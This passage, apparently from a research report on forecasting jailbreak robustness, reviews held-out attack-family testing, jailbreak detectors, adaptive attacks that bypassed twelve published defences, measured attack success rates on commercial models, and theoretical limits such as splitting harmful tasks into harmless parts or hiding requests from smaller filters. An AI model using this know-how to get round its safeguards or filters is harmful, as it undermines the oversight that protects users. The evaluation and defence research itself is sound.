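A developer who ran only regression tests would report 97%. For a family nobody has found yet, 48% is a better but very uncertain guess, because the five results range from 15% to 80%. If the next family is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, there is a one in six chance that the defence will do worse against it than against optimised suffixes. With k families in the test, that chance is 1/(k + 1). Reducing it to 5% would take 19 families, more than the 17 mechanisms in the MLCommons taxonomy.

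New families can account for a large share of successful attacks even when they are rare. Suppose that 6% of attempts come from new families, as in the earlier Good–Turing example. The defence in the table would then let through attacks from new families equal to 3.1% of all attempts (6% × 52%) and attacks from known families equal to 2.4% (94% × 2.6%). More than half of the successful attacks would therefore come from new families.

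The test is easy to spoil. If testers set aside a random fifth of all prompts instead of a whole family, every family stays in the training data and the result will be close to 97%. Something similar happens if the taxonomy splits one mechanism into two families, because a defence tested on one has still been trained on the other. A language model's pretraining data may also include web pages about a famous attack, even if its developer left that attack out of safety training. Sorting attacks by date helps with this, since an attack that became public after a model's training ended can't be in its training data.

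### A detector that kept up with familiar attacks and missed new ones

Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 ordinary requests dated from February to December 2023, and trained a detector on the first month. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. They then retrained it every week, using its own classifications of that week's prompts as training labels. Retraining cut the share of jailbreaks missed over the whole period from 4% to 0.3%, with a false alarm on one ordinary request in 1,000. Having people label every prompt gave the same result.

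The researchers also built a detector that judges a prompt by its effect rather than its wording. When a model gives a harmful reply, the detector swaps the request inside the prompt for ten other harmful requests and checks whether the model answers those too. They tried both detectors on AutoDAN and GCG, two automated attacks that were not in the 2023 collection.

| Attacks | Caught by the retrained detector | Caught by the effect-based detector |
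|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks in the 2023 collection | 99.8% | 95.9% |
| AutoDAN | 10% | 51% |
| GCG | 14% | 79% |

The first row allows false alarms on 1% of ordinary requests. All the figures count only attacks that produced a harmful answer, except the 99.8%, which covers every attempt.

The drop from 99.8% to 10% and 14% is the same kind of gap as in the invented table, but with real attacks. Weekly retraining worked because the 2023 jailbreaks changed slowly, and the way Piet and colleagues built their collection made the change look even slower. About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks reuse just 76 prompts, each time with a different harmful request. The 0.3% therefore shows how well a detector can follow a shifting mix of similar prompts. It was also measured on single messages from attackers who were not trying to evade the detector.

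The effect-based detector did much better on the unfamiliar attacks because a jailbreak from a new family still has to make the model answer harmful requests. But it acts only after the model has produced a harmful reply, and it missed almost half of the successful AutoDAN attacks, so it is better suited to finding new families than to blocking them.

### Patching after the first few examples

A defence that fails against the first attack from a new family may still stop later ones if the developer can generalise from a few examples, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave say some methods allow. Something like the effect-based detector could find those examples. Piet and colleagues combined their two detectors and caught 99.9% of jailbreaks, with false alarms rising from 1% to 1.1%. However, they measured this on the 2023 collection, so the result doesn't show how many GCG prompts the retrained detector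 would have needed before it recognised the rest.

The leave-one-out test can measure this with one more step. After the first result, the tester gives the defence one example of the missing family, then five, then 25, and measures how many of the remaining attacks it blocks each time. Suppose two defences both block 15% of optimised suffixes at first. If five examples raise one to 90% and the other to only 20%, the first developer needs a handful of reports, while the second may need hundreds. The tester should also count refusals of harmless requests at each step, because the easiest way to generalise from five examples is to block everything that looks vaguely like them. Anthropic's patch for Fable 5 caused this kind of problem for people with harmless coding requests.

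Even a perfect result would apply only to attacks that someone reports or a monitor catches. It would also leave out the time a developer takes to notice the attack and release a patch, which is part of exposure time. OpenAI describes a round-the-clock rapid-response programme for Astra but gives no figures on how quickly it releases patches or how much of an attack family they cover.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapted

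Every attack so far in this section was a fixed piece of text, written without the defence in mind. Real attackers can study a defence and adapt to it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, describes attacks adapted to twelve published defences. In the original evaluations of most of these defences, almost no attacks succeeded. The team used automated search, reinforcement learning and human testers, choosing the method that seemed most promising for each defence.

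| Type of defence | Defence | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| | RPO | 96% to 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Checks that rely on a secret | MELON | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |
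| | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |

On a standard set of fixed attacks, the rate at which attacks succeeded had been as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching and 2% against MetaSecAlign, but the same defences looked almost useless in the other test.

The team also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants, who found successful attacks in every scenario they faced. On a subset used to compare them with automated search, the participants collectively succeeded 100% of the time and the automated search 69%. This shows that a defence can survive a strong automated search and still fail against people. It doesn't show that a typical person beats the software, because the comparison is between a whole crowd and one search method.

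Only two of the twelve defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are mainly meant to stop jailbreaks. Most of the others target prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or document hijack a model that is working for someone else. Nasr and colleagues also used plenty of computing and did not try to measure the resources each break required. Their results show that the defences could be broken, but not that an attacker with ordinary resources could break them. They also do not show how a commercial product with account bans and several layers of safeguards would have fared.

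The team only adapted ideas that were already public, which is the most important detail for forecasting. As with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the number of attack families did not change, so the defences in the table could all fail even if the discovery rate were zero.

A tester therefore has two separate things to vary: whether the family is familiar to the defence, and whether the attacker adjusts to it.

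| | Fixed prompts | Attackers who adjust to the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Families used in training | Do the old fixes still work? | Can a known idea get through in a new form? |
| Families left out of training | Does protection carry over to a new idea? | What happens when a skilled attacker has a new idea? |

The bottom right cell is closest to what a forecaster wants to know, and it is the hardest to fill. Success in any of the other three cells does not guarantee success in that one.

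### Old attacks on recent Claude models

Commercial models show the same difference between fixed and adaptive attacks. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* first appeared in June 2026 and has since added Fable 5.1. It used 7,826 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful.

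| Attack method | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises, such as ciphers and role-play templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| Persuasive rewording, one attempt | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Automated search that reacts to refusals | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

All of these methods were public well before the models came out. Anthropic's safeguards stopped almost all attacks that used fixed disguises, but the search still worked on one request in 12 for Opus 4.8 and one in 20 for Fable 5. The search is harder to train against than a known template because it produces different wording every time. About half of its successes against Fable 5 came at the first step, when the attacking model had learned little or nothing from refusals, so adjusting to the target may not be the main reason the search succeeds.

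Part of Fable 5's advantage came from not replying. It returned a non-empty reply to 56% of the attempts in the persuasion and search tests, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. Among the search attempts that got a reply, the success rates were nearly equal, at 9.7% and 10.1%. Not replying may well protect against unfamiliar families too, since it doesn't require the model to recognise a particular trick, but it makes the model less useful to harmless users if it is equally reluctant to answer them.

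The result for Fable 5.1 supports regression testing. Persuasive rewording had nearly stopped working on Fable 5, but it worked on one request in 13 on Fable 5.1. A different model carried out the attacks on Fable 5.1, so the size of the change is uncertain. Still, protection against an old attack family can evidently weaken between versions, and a forecast will be too optimistic if it assumes that families that have stopped working will never work again.

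### GPT-6 Astra and the advantage of moving last

Nasr and colleagues argue that training on a fixed set of attacks doesn't generalise, and that the training that has worked, on image models, generated new attacks throughout. Even that training protected models only against the kinds of attack it used. OpenAI's recent work tests how far automated attackers can extend that range. The company uses attacker models, including one called GPT-Red, to generate jailbreaks, and trains its main models to resist them.

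To check whether this protection generalises, OpenAI assembled a fixed set of jailbreaks and took half of the prompts in each category from a held-out attacker, one that had produced no training data. It reports a single score for both halves. The last column below shows the lowest score Astra could have had on the held-out half, calculated by assuming that all its failures were there.

| Subject | Attacks refused by GPT-5.6 Sol | Attacks refused by GPT-6 Astra | Lowest possible score for Astra on the held-out half |
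|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% | 94.6% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% | 96.4% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% | 89.4% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% | 96.6% |
| Cyber | 59.0% | 91.5% | 83.0% |

These floors are well above GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on the full set, so Astra's protection extended to prompts from an attacker it had not trained against. But the score gap greatly exaggerates the difference in robustness, because OpenAI had instructed the attackers to jailbreak earlier models.

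An extreme example shows how large this selection effect can be. Suppose two models are equally robust, and each fails on a random 5% of jailbreaks. An attacker tries 10,000 prompts on the older model and keeps the 500 that work. The older model will refuse none of those 500 and the newer one will refuse about 475, so they score 0% and about 95%, even though an attacker starting from scratch would find them equally easy to break.

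OpenAI's set was less extreme, since the older models did refuse some of the prompts, and the company says their low scores were to be expected. The commentary *GPT 6 Astra the System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* makes the same point by saying that Astra gets to "move last". But timing can't fully explain why Astra refused 97.3% of the high-risk biology prompts. Two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, also came after the targets of these attacks, and they refused only 85.8% and 73.8%.

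A fairer comparison lets attackers work on each model directly. OpenAI did this in the multi-turn test described earlier, in which attackers adjust as they go, and Astra did better than its predecessors. The company calls this promising evidence of generalisation, because the attackers were held out and "quite different" from those used in training. But *GPT 6 Astra the System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* says the worst-case result is far from 100% and concludes that a determined attacker will still jailbreak the model. Both of OpenAI's tests left out the classifiers and monitors that protect the finished product, so they are evidence about only one layer of its safeguards.

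### How well a developer's own attackers represent an unknown family

Of the evidence in this section, Astra's multi-turn test comes closest to the bottom right cell of the earlier table, because its attackers were both unfamiliar and able to adjust. How well its results apply to a family nobody has imagined depends on how much the held-out attackers differ from those used in training. Two separately trained attacker models can still find the same few mechanisms, especially if one company built both. Holding out an attacker is therefore a weaker test than holding out a family, unless someone sorts its jailbreaks by mechanism and confirms that some of those mechanisms were missing from the training data.

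Prompt injection offers a rare chance to compare a developer's attackers with someone else's. Against OpenAI's own automated attackers, the share of queries on which its models resisted indirect injections rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra, an eighteenfold drop in failures. Gray Swan, an outside testing company, supplied 1,810 attacks from its arena. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate of those attacks fell from 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% against Astra, about a threefold drop. Some of the difference between the two drops comes from the measures, because a few weak scenarios can dominate a result based on 15 attempts. Still, we would expect this difference if a model improves most against the attackers its developer builds, and it is a reason to discount scores against those attackers when predicting how a model will do against other people's attacks.

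Automated attackers also can't find a family that depends on a feature the model doesn't have yet. Three main families, for example, need features that ChatGPT lacked at launch.

On the other hand, many jailbreaks that work in practice are new versions of old ideas, like the ciphers that made up most of the collection from Anthropic's bounty programme and the government institutes. An automated attacker that rewords and recombines known techniques is a reasonable substitute for most of the attacks a developer will face in the months after a release. Astra's results justify more confidence against those attacks than a regression test would. For a family with a new mechanism, a forecaster should treat the same scores as closer to a best case than an average.

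Historical data could give a better estimate of the discount. A developer could freeze a defence, record how well it does against held-out attackers, and then test it on each family that becomes public over the following year. If defences that stop 95% of held-out attacks typically stop only 60% of attacks from the next year's new families, forecasts should use 60%.

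## Comparing jailbreaks with image classifiers and software security

Records of how well language-model safeguards hold up over time are still short. Older fields have longer records, which a forecaster can use as reference classes, meaning groups of similar past cases. The forecaster starts with the share of those cases that had a given outcome, then adjusts for known differences.

A good reference class matches the new case in what counts as failure, how hard the attackers try and what the defenders can do in response. It should also include defences that didn't collapse, since people mostly remember the ones that did. None of the fields below matches jailbreaks in all these respects, so a forecaster needs to know in which direction each is likely to bias an estimate.

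### Thirty-two defences for image classifiers

People were attacking machine learning systems well before deep learning. John Graham-Cumming described how to beat an adaptive spam filter in 2004. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that changing a photograph too slightly for a person to notice could make a neural network misclassify it. Such images are called adversarial examples. Over the next few years researchers published many defences against them, and other researchers attacked each defence with methods adapted to it.

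In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed all ten of the methods for detecting adversarial examples that they attacked. In 2018, they and Anish Athalye examined nine defences accepted at one machine-learning conference and broke six completely and one partly. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen of the defences they chose, even though their inventors had already tested them with adaptive attacks.

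That makes 30 out of 32, so the rule of succession gives a 91% chance (31/34) that the next published defence will break too. But the 2018 round is a fairer sample than the other two, because it covered the papers at one conference that met stated criteria, whereas in the other rounds the attackers picked their targets. The 2018 round alone gives 73% (8/11), or 64% if the partial break doesn't count. The cases also weren't independent, because all seven defences that were broken in 2018 hid the signal that attack software follows but left the adversarial examples in place.

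"Broken" in these rounds means that a defence did far worse than its inventors had reported. A defence could pass that test and still be weak. One of the two defences that were not broken in 2018 was adversarial training, which trains a classifier on attacked images. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests old and new models with the same attacks, that defence classifies 44.04% of attacked images correctly. Four other published defences on the leaderboard score below 2%.

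The rounds of defence and attack continued after 2020. A 2024 defence called Ensemble Everything Everywhere did well against the leaderboard's standard attacks. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes a stronger attack, built for that defence, which showed that its worst-case robustness was not high.

### Slow gains on a fixed test

A tally of broken defences doesn't show whether the best defence is improving. RobustBench does show this, because its rules for attackers stay the same. Its best-known test uses CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes such as "frog" and "truck". The attacker has a full copy of the classifier and may change each colour value in the picture by at most 8 steps on a 255-step scale. Adversarial training looks for the classifier f that minimises

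average over pictures of [ max over δ of L(f(x + δ), y) ], with every entry of δ between −8/255 and 8/255

where x is a picture, y its correct label, δ the attacker's change and L the penalty for a wrong answer. The inner maximum is the most damaging change that the rules allow. Since the rules define every allowed change, software can search for that maximum directly, during training as well as testing.

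| Best entry by | Correct on attacked pictures | Same model on unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% | 87.14% |
| 2019 | 59.53% | 89.69% |
| October 2020 | 65.87% | 91.10% |
| March 2021 | 66.56% | 92.23% |
| 2023 | 71.07% | 93.27% |
| 2024 | 73.71% | 93.68% |

The best score rose by almost 22 points between 2018 and October 2020, and by about 8 over the next four years. It then stopped rising. The 2024 entry still led in April 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked it first that June. Extending the 2020–24 trend would have given a score of about 77% by April 2026.

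The pause may partly be due to less effort. Much of the field had moved on to language models by then. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) took 98 robust CIFAR-10 models from the leaderboard, none of them published after 2024. As with jailbreak families, a flat count over time could result from either a harder problem or fewer people working on it.

A forecaster should ask which attack produced a score, because a stronger attack can erase an apparent advance. Adding MeanSparse, a 2024 method, to the leading model seemed to raise its score to 75.28%. A stronger attack cut that to 73.10%, which is below the leading model's score without MeanSparse. Bunzel's paper still gives the 75.28%.

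Robust image classifiers also tend to be less accurate on unaltered pictures, much as stricter safeguards refuse more harmless requests. Bunzel found that the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models averaged 93.65% accuracy on such pictures, about six points below the best ordinary classifier. The gap has been shrinking, though. In the table, this accuracy rose along with robustness, so defenders did not simply trade one for the other.

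The team behind the 2024 record also estimated where the gains would end. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained models of many sizes on varying amounts of artificial CIFAR-10 data and fitted a formula to the results:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

L is the remaining error penalty, N the number of parameters and D the number of training pictures. The first two terms shrink towards zero as N and D grow, but E stays constant. The fitted curve levels off with about 90% of attacked pictures classified correctly. Reaching that level would take roughly 10^30 arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips available at the time. The record model used more than 10^21, so this could be close to a billion times as many.

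Bartoldson and colleagues then showed attacked pictures to people, who got only about 90% right. In roughly a tenth of cases, the attack had changed the picture so much that its original label no longer fitted. Five years earlier, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) had called the gap between humans and machines "astonishingly large", and it was still substantial, at 74% for machines and about 90% for people. But a classifier as good as a person would still have failed about a tenth of the test, so defining "solved" as a perfect score would have set a target that even people can't meet.

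The 90% ceiling is less certain than the slow progress up to 2024. The formula is based on models with at most 316 million parameters, and the estimate extrapolates it across many orders of magnitude. The estimate also assumes today's training methods, but Bartoldson and colleagues expect better algorithms to help.

### What forecasters expected in 2021

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four AI benchmarks, including this CIFAR-10 robustness test, for June 30 of each of the next four years. The forecasters expected a score of 70.4% on the robustness test by June 2022. The best score by then was still the 66.6% from March 2021, and no entry passed 70.4% until 2023.

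Robustness was the only one of the four benchmarks where progress fell short of the forecast. Forecasters had expected AI to solve 12.7% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, and it solved 50.3%. Their error on robustness was much smaller, and the outcome was within the range they had considered possible. The robustness result is a reason not to assume that safeguards will improve as quickly as the models they protect, though one question in one year can't establish that people usually overestimate progress on robustness.

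In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) scored the next round of forecasts for MATH and for MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Two of the lessons also apply to jailbreaks. A new model can be worse than an older one in some respects, as Claude Fable 5.1 apparently was at resisting persuasive rewording. Most novice forecasters also give ranges that are too narrow.

### Superhuman Go programs

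*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports attacks that won more than 97% of games against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, at settings where it plays better than any human. The attacking programs were poor at Go in general and lost to amateurs, but they had learned to exploit one blind spot in KataGo. They succeeded even though Go should favour defenders, since the rules limit each player to legal moves, a loss is easy to recognise, and programs learn by playing against opponents who are trying to beat them.

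Training the attackers took up to 14% as much computing power as training KataGo. Few people could match that share when attacking a leading language model. But human experts could learn the winning strategy and use it against several other superhuman programs, so copying the attack took far less effort than finding it, as with universal jailbreaks.

KataGo's defenders then trained it on games against the attack, but the underlying weakness remained. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested three defenses: training on hand-constructed positions, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of neural network. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with new versions of the same basic strategy, which would count as one family in jailbreak terms.

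The Go results are close to a controlled experiment on whether a patch generalises. They are weaker evidence of how often other kinds of defence would succeed, because nearly all of them concern one program and one weakness.

### Old and secret flaws in ordinary software

Security engineers have long argued about whether finding and fixing flaws makes software safer or whether the supply of flaws is practically endless. *Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) examined this question in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put unusual effort into security. Of 140 vulnerabilities reported over seven and a half years, about 62% were already in the first version studied.

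Reports of those old flaws became less frequent over time, as we would expect if the supply were running out. The decline was slow, though. Half of the old flaws that were found took at least 2.6 years to find. Ozment and Schechter could see the decline only because they counted flaws in old code separately. Otherwise, flaws in new code would have kept adding to the total and hidden it.

Jailbreak researchers could copy that method by recording whether each new family would have worked on an earlier model or depends on a feature added since. They couldn't copy it exactly, because retraining can change a language model's behaviour everywhere at once and undo an earlier fix. Most of OpenBSD's code stayed the same between versions, so a flaw removed from it usually stayed removed.

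*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), a RAND Corporation study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, examined more than 200 software flaws that attackers had kept secret, along with the programs written to exploit them. The flaws lasted 6.9 years on average before becoming public. A quarter lasted less than about 1.5 years, and another quarter lasted more than 9.5 years. In a typical year, someone else found and disclosed only about 5.7% of the flaws in a stockpile.

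The 5.7% figure is a better guide to secret jailbreaks than the 6.9 years, because it measures rediscovery separately from the lifespan of the product. It is probably still too low for jailbreaks, because finding a flaw in compiled software takes specialist skill, while anyone can type into a chatbot, and people who try to jailbreak one often have the same ideas. Lifetimes also vary widely, so a forecaster who assumes a single half-life for all secret jailbreaks will miss the few that last for years.

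*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) defends comparing machine learning with software in general. Machine learning is statistical, so a defender may not be able to tell an attack from an unusual but innocent input, and the models are hard to interpret. But security engineers already deal with bugs that appear only some of the time and with programs too large for anyone to understand fully. The methods they developed for these problems, such as layered defences and monitoring, should carry over to machine learning better than their figures do.

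### When public attack led to confidence in cryptography

Cryptographers publish their designs and invite everyone to break them. AES, the cipher that protects most internet traffic, won an open competition and became an American standard in 2001. Over the next two decades, researchers found no attack on the full cipher in normal use that was much faster than guessing keys. Their failure is good evidence that AES is secure, because many skilled people tried, knew the whole design and would have become famous by succeeding.

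SIKE was a candidate for protecting data against future quantum computers, and its underlying idea had been public since 2011. In July 2022 NIST advanced it to another round of its selection process. Within weeks, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that broke one version in about an hour on a single processor core. The attack used a 1997 theorem that earlier analysts had not connected to SIKE. The eleven years without a serious break were weaker evidence of security than they had seemed, because far fewer people had studied SIKE than AES, and hardly any had tried that approach.

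Both designs went a long time without a serious break, so nobody could have told them apart by the length of that period alone. A forecaster who hears that nobody has jailbroken a system for a year should therefore ask how many people tried and how different their methods were.

Cryptographers can also make attacks exponentially harder by lengthening the key, since each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker must try. DES, an older American standard, used 56-bit keys, and in 1998 a machine costing less than $250,000 found one in under three days. AES uses at least 128 bits, which makes the same kind of search 2^72 (almost five billion trillion) times longer and requires very little extra computing from the defender. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, close to a billion times more computing would improve robustness by about 16 points. Nobody has found a setting that makes jailbreaking a language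 model exponentially harder while leaving the model just as useful.

### What carries over to hosted language models

| | Image classifiers | Go programs | Ordinary software | Cryptography | Hosted language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on the attack | A fixed change per pixel | Legal moves | Few | Powers that the designers state in advance | Anything the product accepts |
| What the attacker can study | A full copy | A full copy | Often a full copy | The full design, without the key | Usually only the replies |
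| Patching | None during the test | A new version, while old copies remain | Users must install it | Replacement can take many years | The developer can update every user at once |
| Account bans | No | No | Rarely | No | Yes |
| What counts as failure | A wrong label | A lost game | Usually clear | An attack faster than the design promises | A judgement about harm |

Developers of hosted models have three advantages that defenders of image classifiers lacked: attackers can't copy the model, a patch reaches every user, and the developer can ban anyone caught attempting a jailbreak. Estimates based on image classifiers will therefore tend to understate how much an outsider must spend to jailbreak a hosted model. But they will also tend to be too optimistic about defense, because attackers of image classifiers had to stay within a small, known set of changes, which defenders could search during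 training, and because both sides agreed on what counted as a failure.

An open-weight language model has none of the three advantages and still faces unlimited attacks and disputed definitions of harm. The record of image classifiers is, if anything, an optimistic guide to its robustness.

### Whether language models are the harder problem

In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that a decade of work on adversarial machine learning (ML) has not solved even the simple problem of small changes to pictures. They say the field has now moved to large language models (LLMs), where the problem is harder to define, solve and evaluate. Two of the four researchers, Carlini and Tramèr, led earlier rounds of attacks on image defences.

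Success is harder to define for jailbreaks than for attacks on image classifiers. A classifier that labels a cat as a dog is wrong, but whether a model's answer is harmful depends on context and on who is judging. The attacker's input also has no natural limit. Some inputs produce harmful text trivially, such as a request to repeat a harmful passage the user supplied, and researchers have no agreed rule for excluding them.

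The strongest attacks are also harder to find for language models than for image classifiers. Software can adjust an image in small steps that increase the classifier's error, and it reliably outperforms people. Text can't be adjusted gradually in this way, and "harmfulness" has no formula to maximise. Rando and colleagues point out that human experts still found better attacks on language models than software did. This affects defence as well as testing, because adversarial training depends on generating strong attacks automatically. Without them, developers train mostly against attacks they already know.

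Evaluations are less reliable because testers often use another language model to judge the answers. The judge may count any reply that isn't a refusal as a success, or the attack may also work on the judge. If a defence uses a filter similar to the judge, the two will make the same mistakes and the defence will look nearly perfect. Companies also make evaluation harder by changing their products without announcing it. The workshop version, *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025), adds that quick patches clearly protect users but make it difficult to tell whether the next system is any more robust or only blocks the last attack.

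Rando and colleagues consider several replies. One is that jailbreaks should be easier to stop than adversarial pictures, because a model only has to refuse certain content in every context, whereas a classifier must get every picture right. They answer that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions, which makes it hard even to check that a model never produces the forbidden content. Another reply is that newer models are clearly harder to attack. They accept that this may be true on average but see little improvement in the worst case, so the text is more cautious than the subtitle.

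Given the tests since then, the best reply is that a company can make misuse difficult without solving the general problem. Rando and colleagues discuss a version of this reply and concede that layers of safeguards have clear benefits. But they object that outsiders can't rigorously test complicated, secret systems, and that other industries have suffered when they kept researchers out.

That objection is serious, but it concerns what outsiders can learn rather than how well the layers work. Developers can partly answer it by giving independent teams inside information and fixed versions to attack, as OpenAI has done with UK AISI. A search with a fixed budget also requires only an agreed list of requests and a threshold, not a general definition of harm. FAR.AI's comparison worked this way and separated strong products from weak ones, so this kind of progress can be measured.

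The comparison with image classifiers is also weaker than it looks, because image classifiers are harder to defend in some ways. Rando and colleagues suggest that a field that can't solve the simple problem has little hope with the complicated one. But the CIFAR-10 attacker has a full copy of the classifier and unlimited tries, and the classifier must always answer. A hosted language model can refuse to answer, and its operator can hide its workings and lock the attacker out. Their argument is strong against anyone who expects a guarantee that no jailbreak exists, and much weaker against a claim that a universal jailbreak will cost more than a stated amount.

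They recommend that researchers work on narrow, well-defined problems on which anyone can measure progress. The MLCommons benchmark and FAR.AI's fixed set of attacks are steps in that direction, but both leave out adaptive attackers, who mattered most in the history of image defences.

### How the choice changes a forecast

Suppose a developer announces a new safeguard for a hosted model and reports that almost no attacks get through. A forecaster wants to estimate the probability that outside testers will find a universal jailbreak within a year. The table applies the rule of succession to several records that seem relevant.

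| Reference class | Broken | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Image defences, all three rounds | 30 of 32 | 91% |
| Image defences from the 2018 conference | 7 of 9 | 73% |
| Language-model defences attacked by Nasr and colleagues | 12 of 12 | 93% |
| The four models in FAR.AI's comparison | 2 of 4 | 50% |

The rows differ mainly in how hard the attackers tried. In the first three, experts designed an attack for each defence, while FAR.AI ran the same attacks on every model. If the question is about a skilled team with months to adapt, the first three rows fit better and the forecast should start near 90%. UK AISI's repeated success against GPT-5.6 supports this higher starting point, although its testers had inside information. If the question is about testers limited to a fixed toolkit and $14,000, FAR.AI's record fits better and the forecast should start at 50%, or lower for a developer whose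 last model survived the same test.

When the question doesn't specify the effort, a forecaster can weight the classes by how likely each is to apply. Someone who thinks there is a 70% chance that a capable team will seriously attack the safeguard, and a 30% chance that it will face only ready-made attacks, would get 0.7 × 91% + 0.3 × 50%, or about 79%. Two forecasters who disagree will then probably differ mostly over the 70%, which they can investigate by asking who plans to test the product and for how long.

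## Theoretical limits and capability trends that could change the pattern

A reference class shows how often earlier defences failed, but a forecaster needs a further reason to expect the failures to continue. People could keep finding jailbreaks indefinitely if they are mathematically guaranteed to exist, but if jailbreaks work mainly because today's models are easy to fool, more capable models could end the pattern. Researchers have published arguments and evidence on both sides.

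### Behaviour that training makes rare but doesn't remove

Refusal training makes harmful answers less likely. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that under certain assumptions this can't protect a model against every prompt. They treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P₋ is a badly behaved source, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight on P₋ before any prompt. A prompt changes the weights as evidence changes a forecaster's odds. Each sentence of a suitable prompt multiplies the odds in favour of P₋ by about e^β, where β measures how different the two sources are.

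The theorem guarantees that if α and β are both above zero, some prompt makes the model's next sentence behave almost as badly as P₋ would. If we score behaviour from −1 to +1 and allow a difference of ε from P₋, the number of sentences this takes is at most about

(1/β) × [ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4]

Wolf and colleagues estimate from experiments with Meta's Llama models that ln(1/α) is between 18 and 30 and β is between 5 and 20. With ε = 0.1, the formula gives a prompt length of one to seven sentences. Because the length depends on the logarithm of α, making the behaviour a million times rarer would add fewer than three sentences. Having the model write 1,000 answers and return only the best-behaved one would add fewer than two.

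Refusal training may help attackers in one respect. In the experiments, β was about five times as large in a model with this training as in the version without it. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that the training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out.

The theorem rules out any guarantee that rests only on making harmful behaviour rare, but it gives little information about how much effort an attack would take. The proof constructs the prompt directly from P₋, which attackers don't have access to. Without it, even a short prompt can be very hard to find, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^80 different 20-word strings.

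The guarantee also covers only the model's next sentence, while a universal jailbreak has to elicit long, accurate answers to many requests. The behaviours in the experiments were attitudes, such as disagreeableness, that need no specialist knowledge. A jailbreak can't elicit a good explanation of how to do something dangerous from a model that never learned it. UK AISI reports early evidence that removing some harmful material from the training data can keep a model from learning dangerous skills, though it is unclear how well this works in practice.

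### Harmful tasks split into harmless parts

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) describes a user who asks for the parts of a harmful task in separate conversations and then combines them. In the earlier example of the restaurant's secret soup, a customer who knows that the soup consists of a stock, a spice paste and a garnish could ask for three ordinary recipes without mentioning the soup. A filter that judges one exchange at a time can't stop this unless it also blocks many innocent requests.

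The argument depends on the user knowing how to divide the task and reassemble the results, which Glukhov and colleagues concede can be a strong assumption. In the extreme case, a user could obtain any forbidden text one letter at a time, but only by already knowing the text. Specialists can often plan the parts, but novices, who have the most to gain from the model's help, often can't unless the model also supplies the plan.

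Glukhov and colleagues also apply Rice's theorem to filters that judge code. The theorem implies that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour is acceptable. It assumes computers with unlimited memory, so it doesn't strictly apply to real ones, but virus detection shows that the problem is hard in practice too.

These results rule out a perfect filter for single exchanges, but splitting a task still takes expertise and extra requests. The extra requests give the developer more chances to notice a pattern across an account, and Glukhov and colleagues recommend access controls and user monitoring.

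Splitting requires a new plan for each task, so it isn't a universal jailbreak in the usual sense, and a tester who grades answers one at a time would record no failure. Attackers could therefore cause more harm this way without any change in the rate at which new jailbreak families are discovered.

### Filters with less computing power than the model

Developers run classifiers on a huge number of requests, so they usually make them much smaller than the model they protect. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows that this difference in size can defeat a filter. Its main theorem is that for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is a language model and a source of harmful prompts for it such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the harmless ones.

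The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are cryptographic puzzles that are quick to make but impossible to solve without a long computation. In the proof, such a puzzle hides a harmful request, and the model has time to solve it but the filter doesn't.

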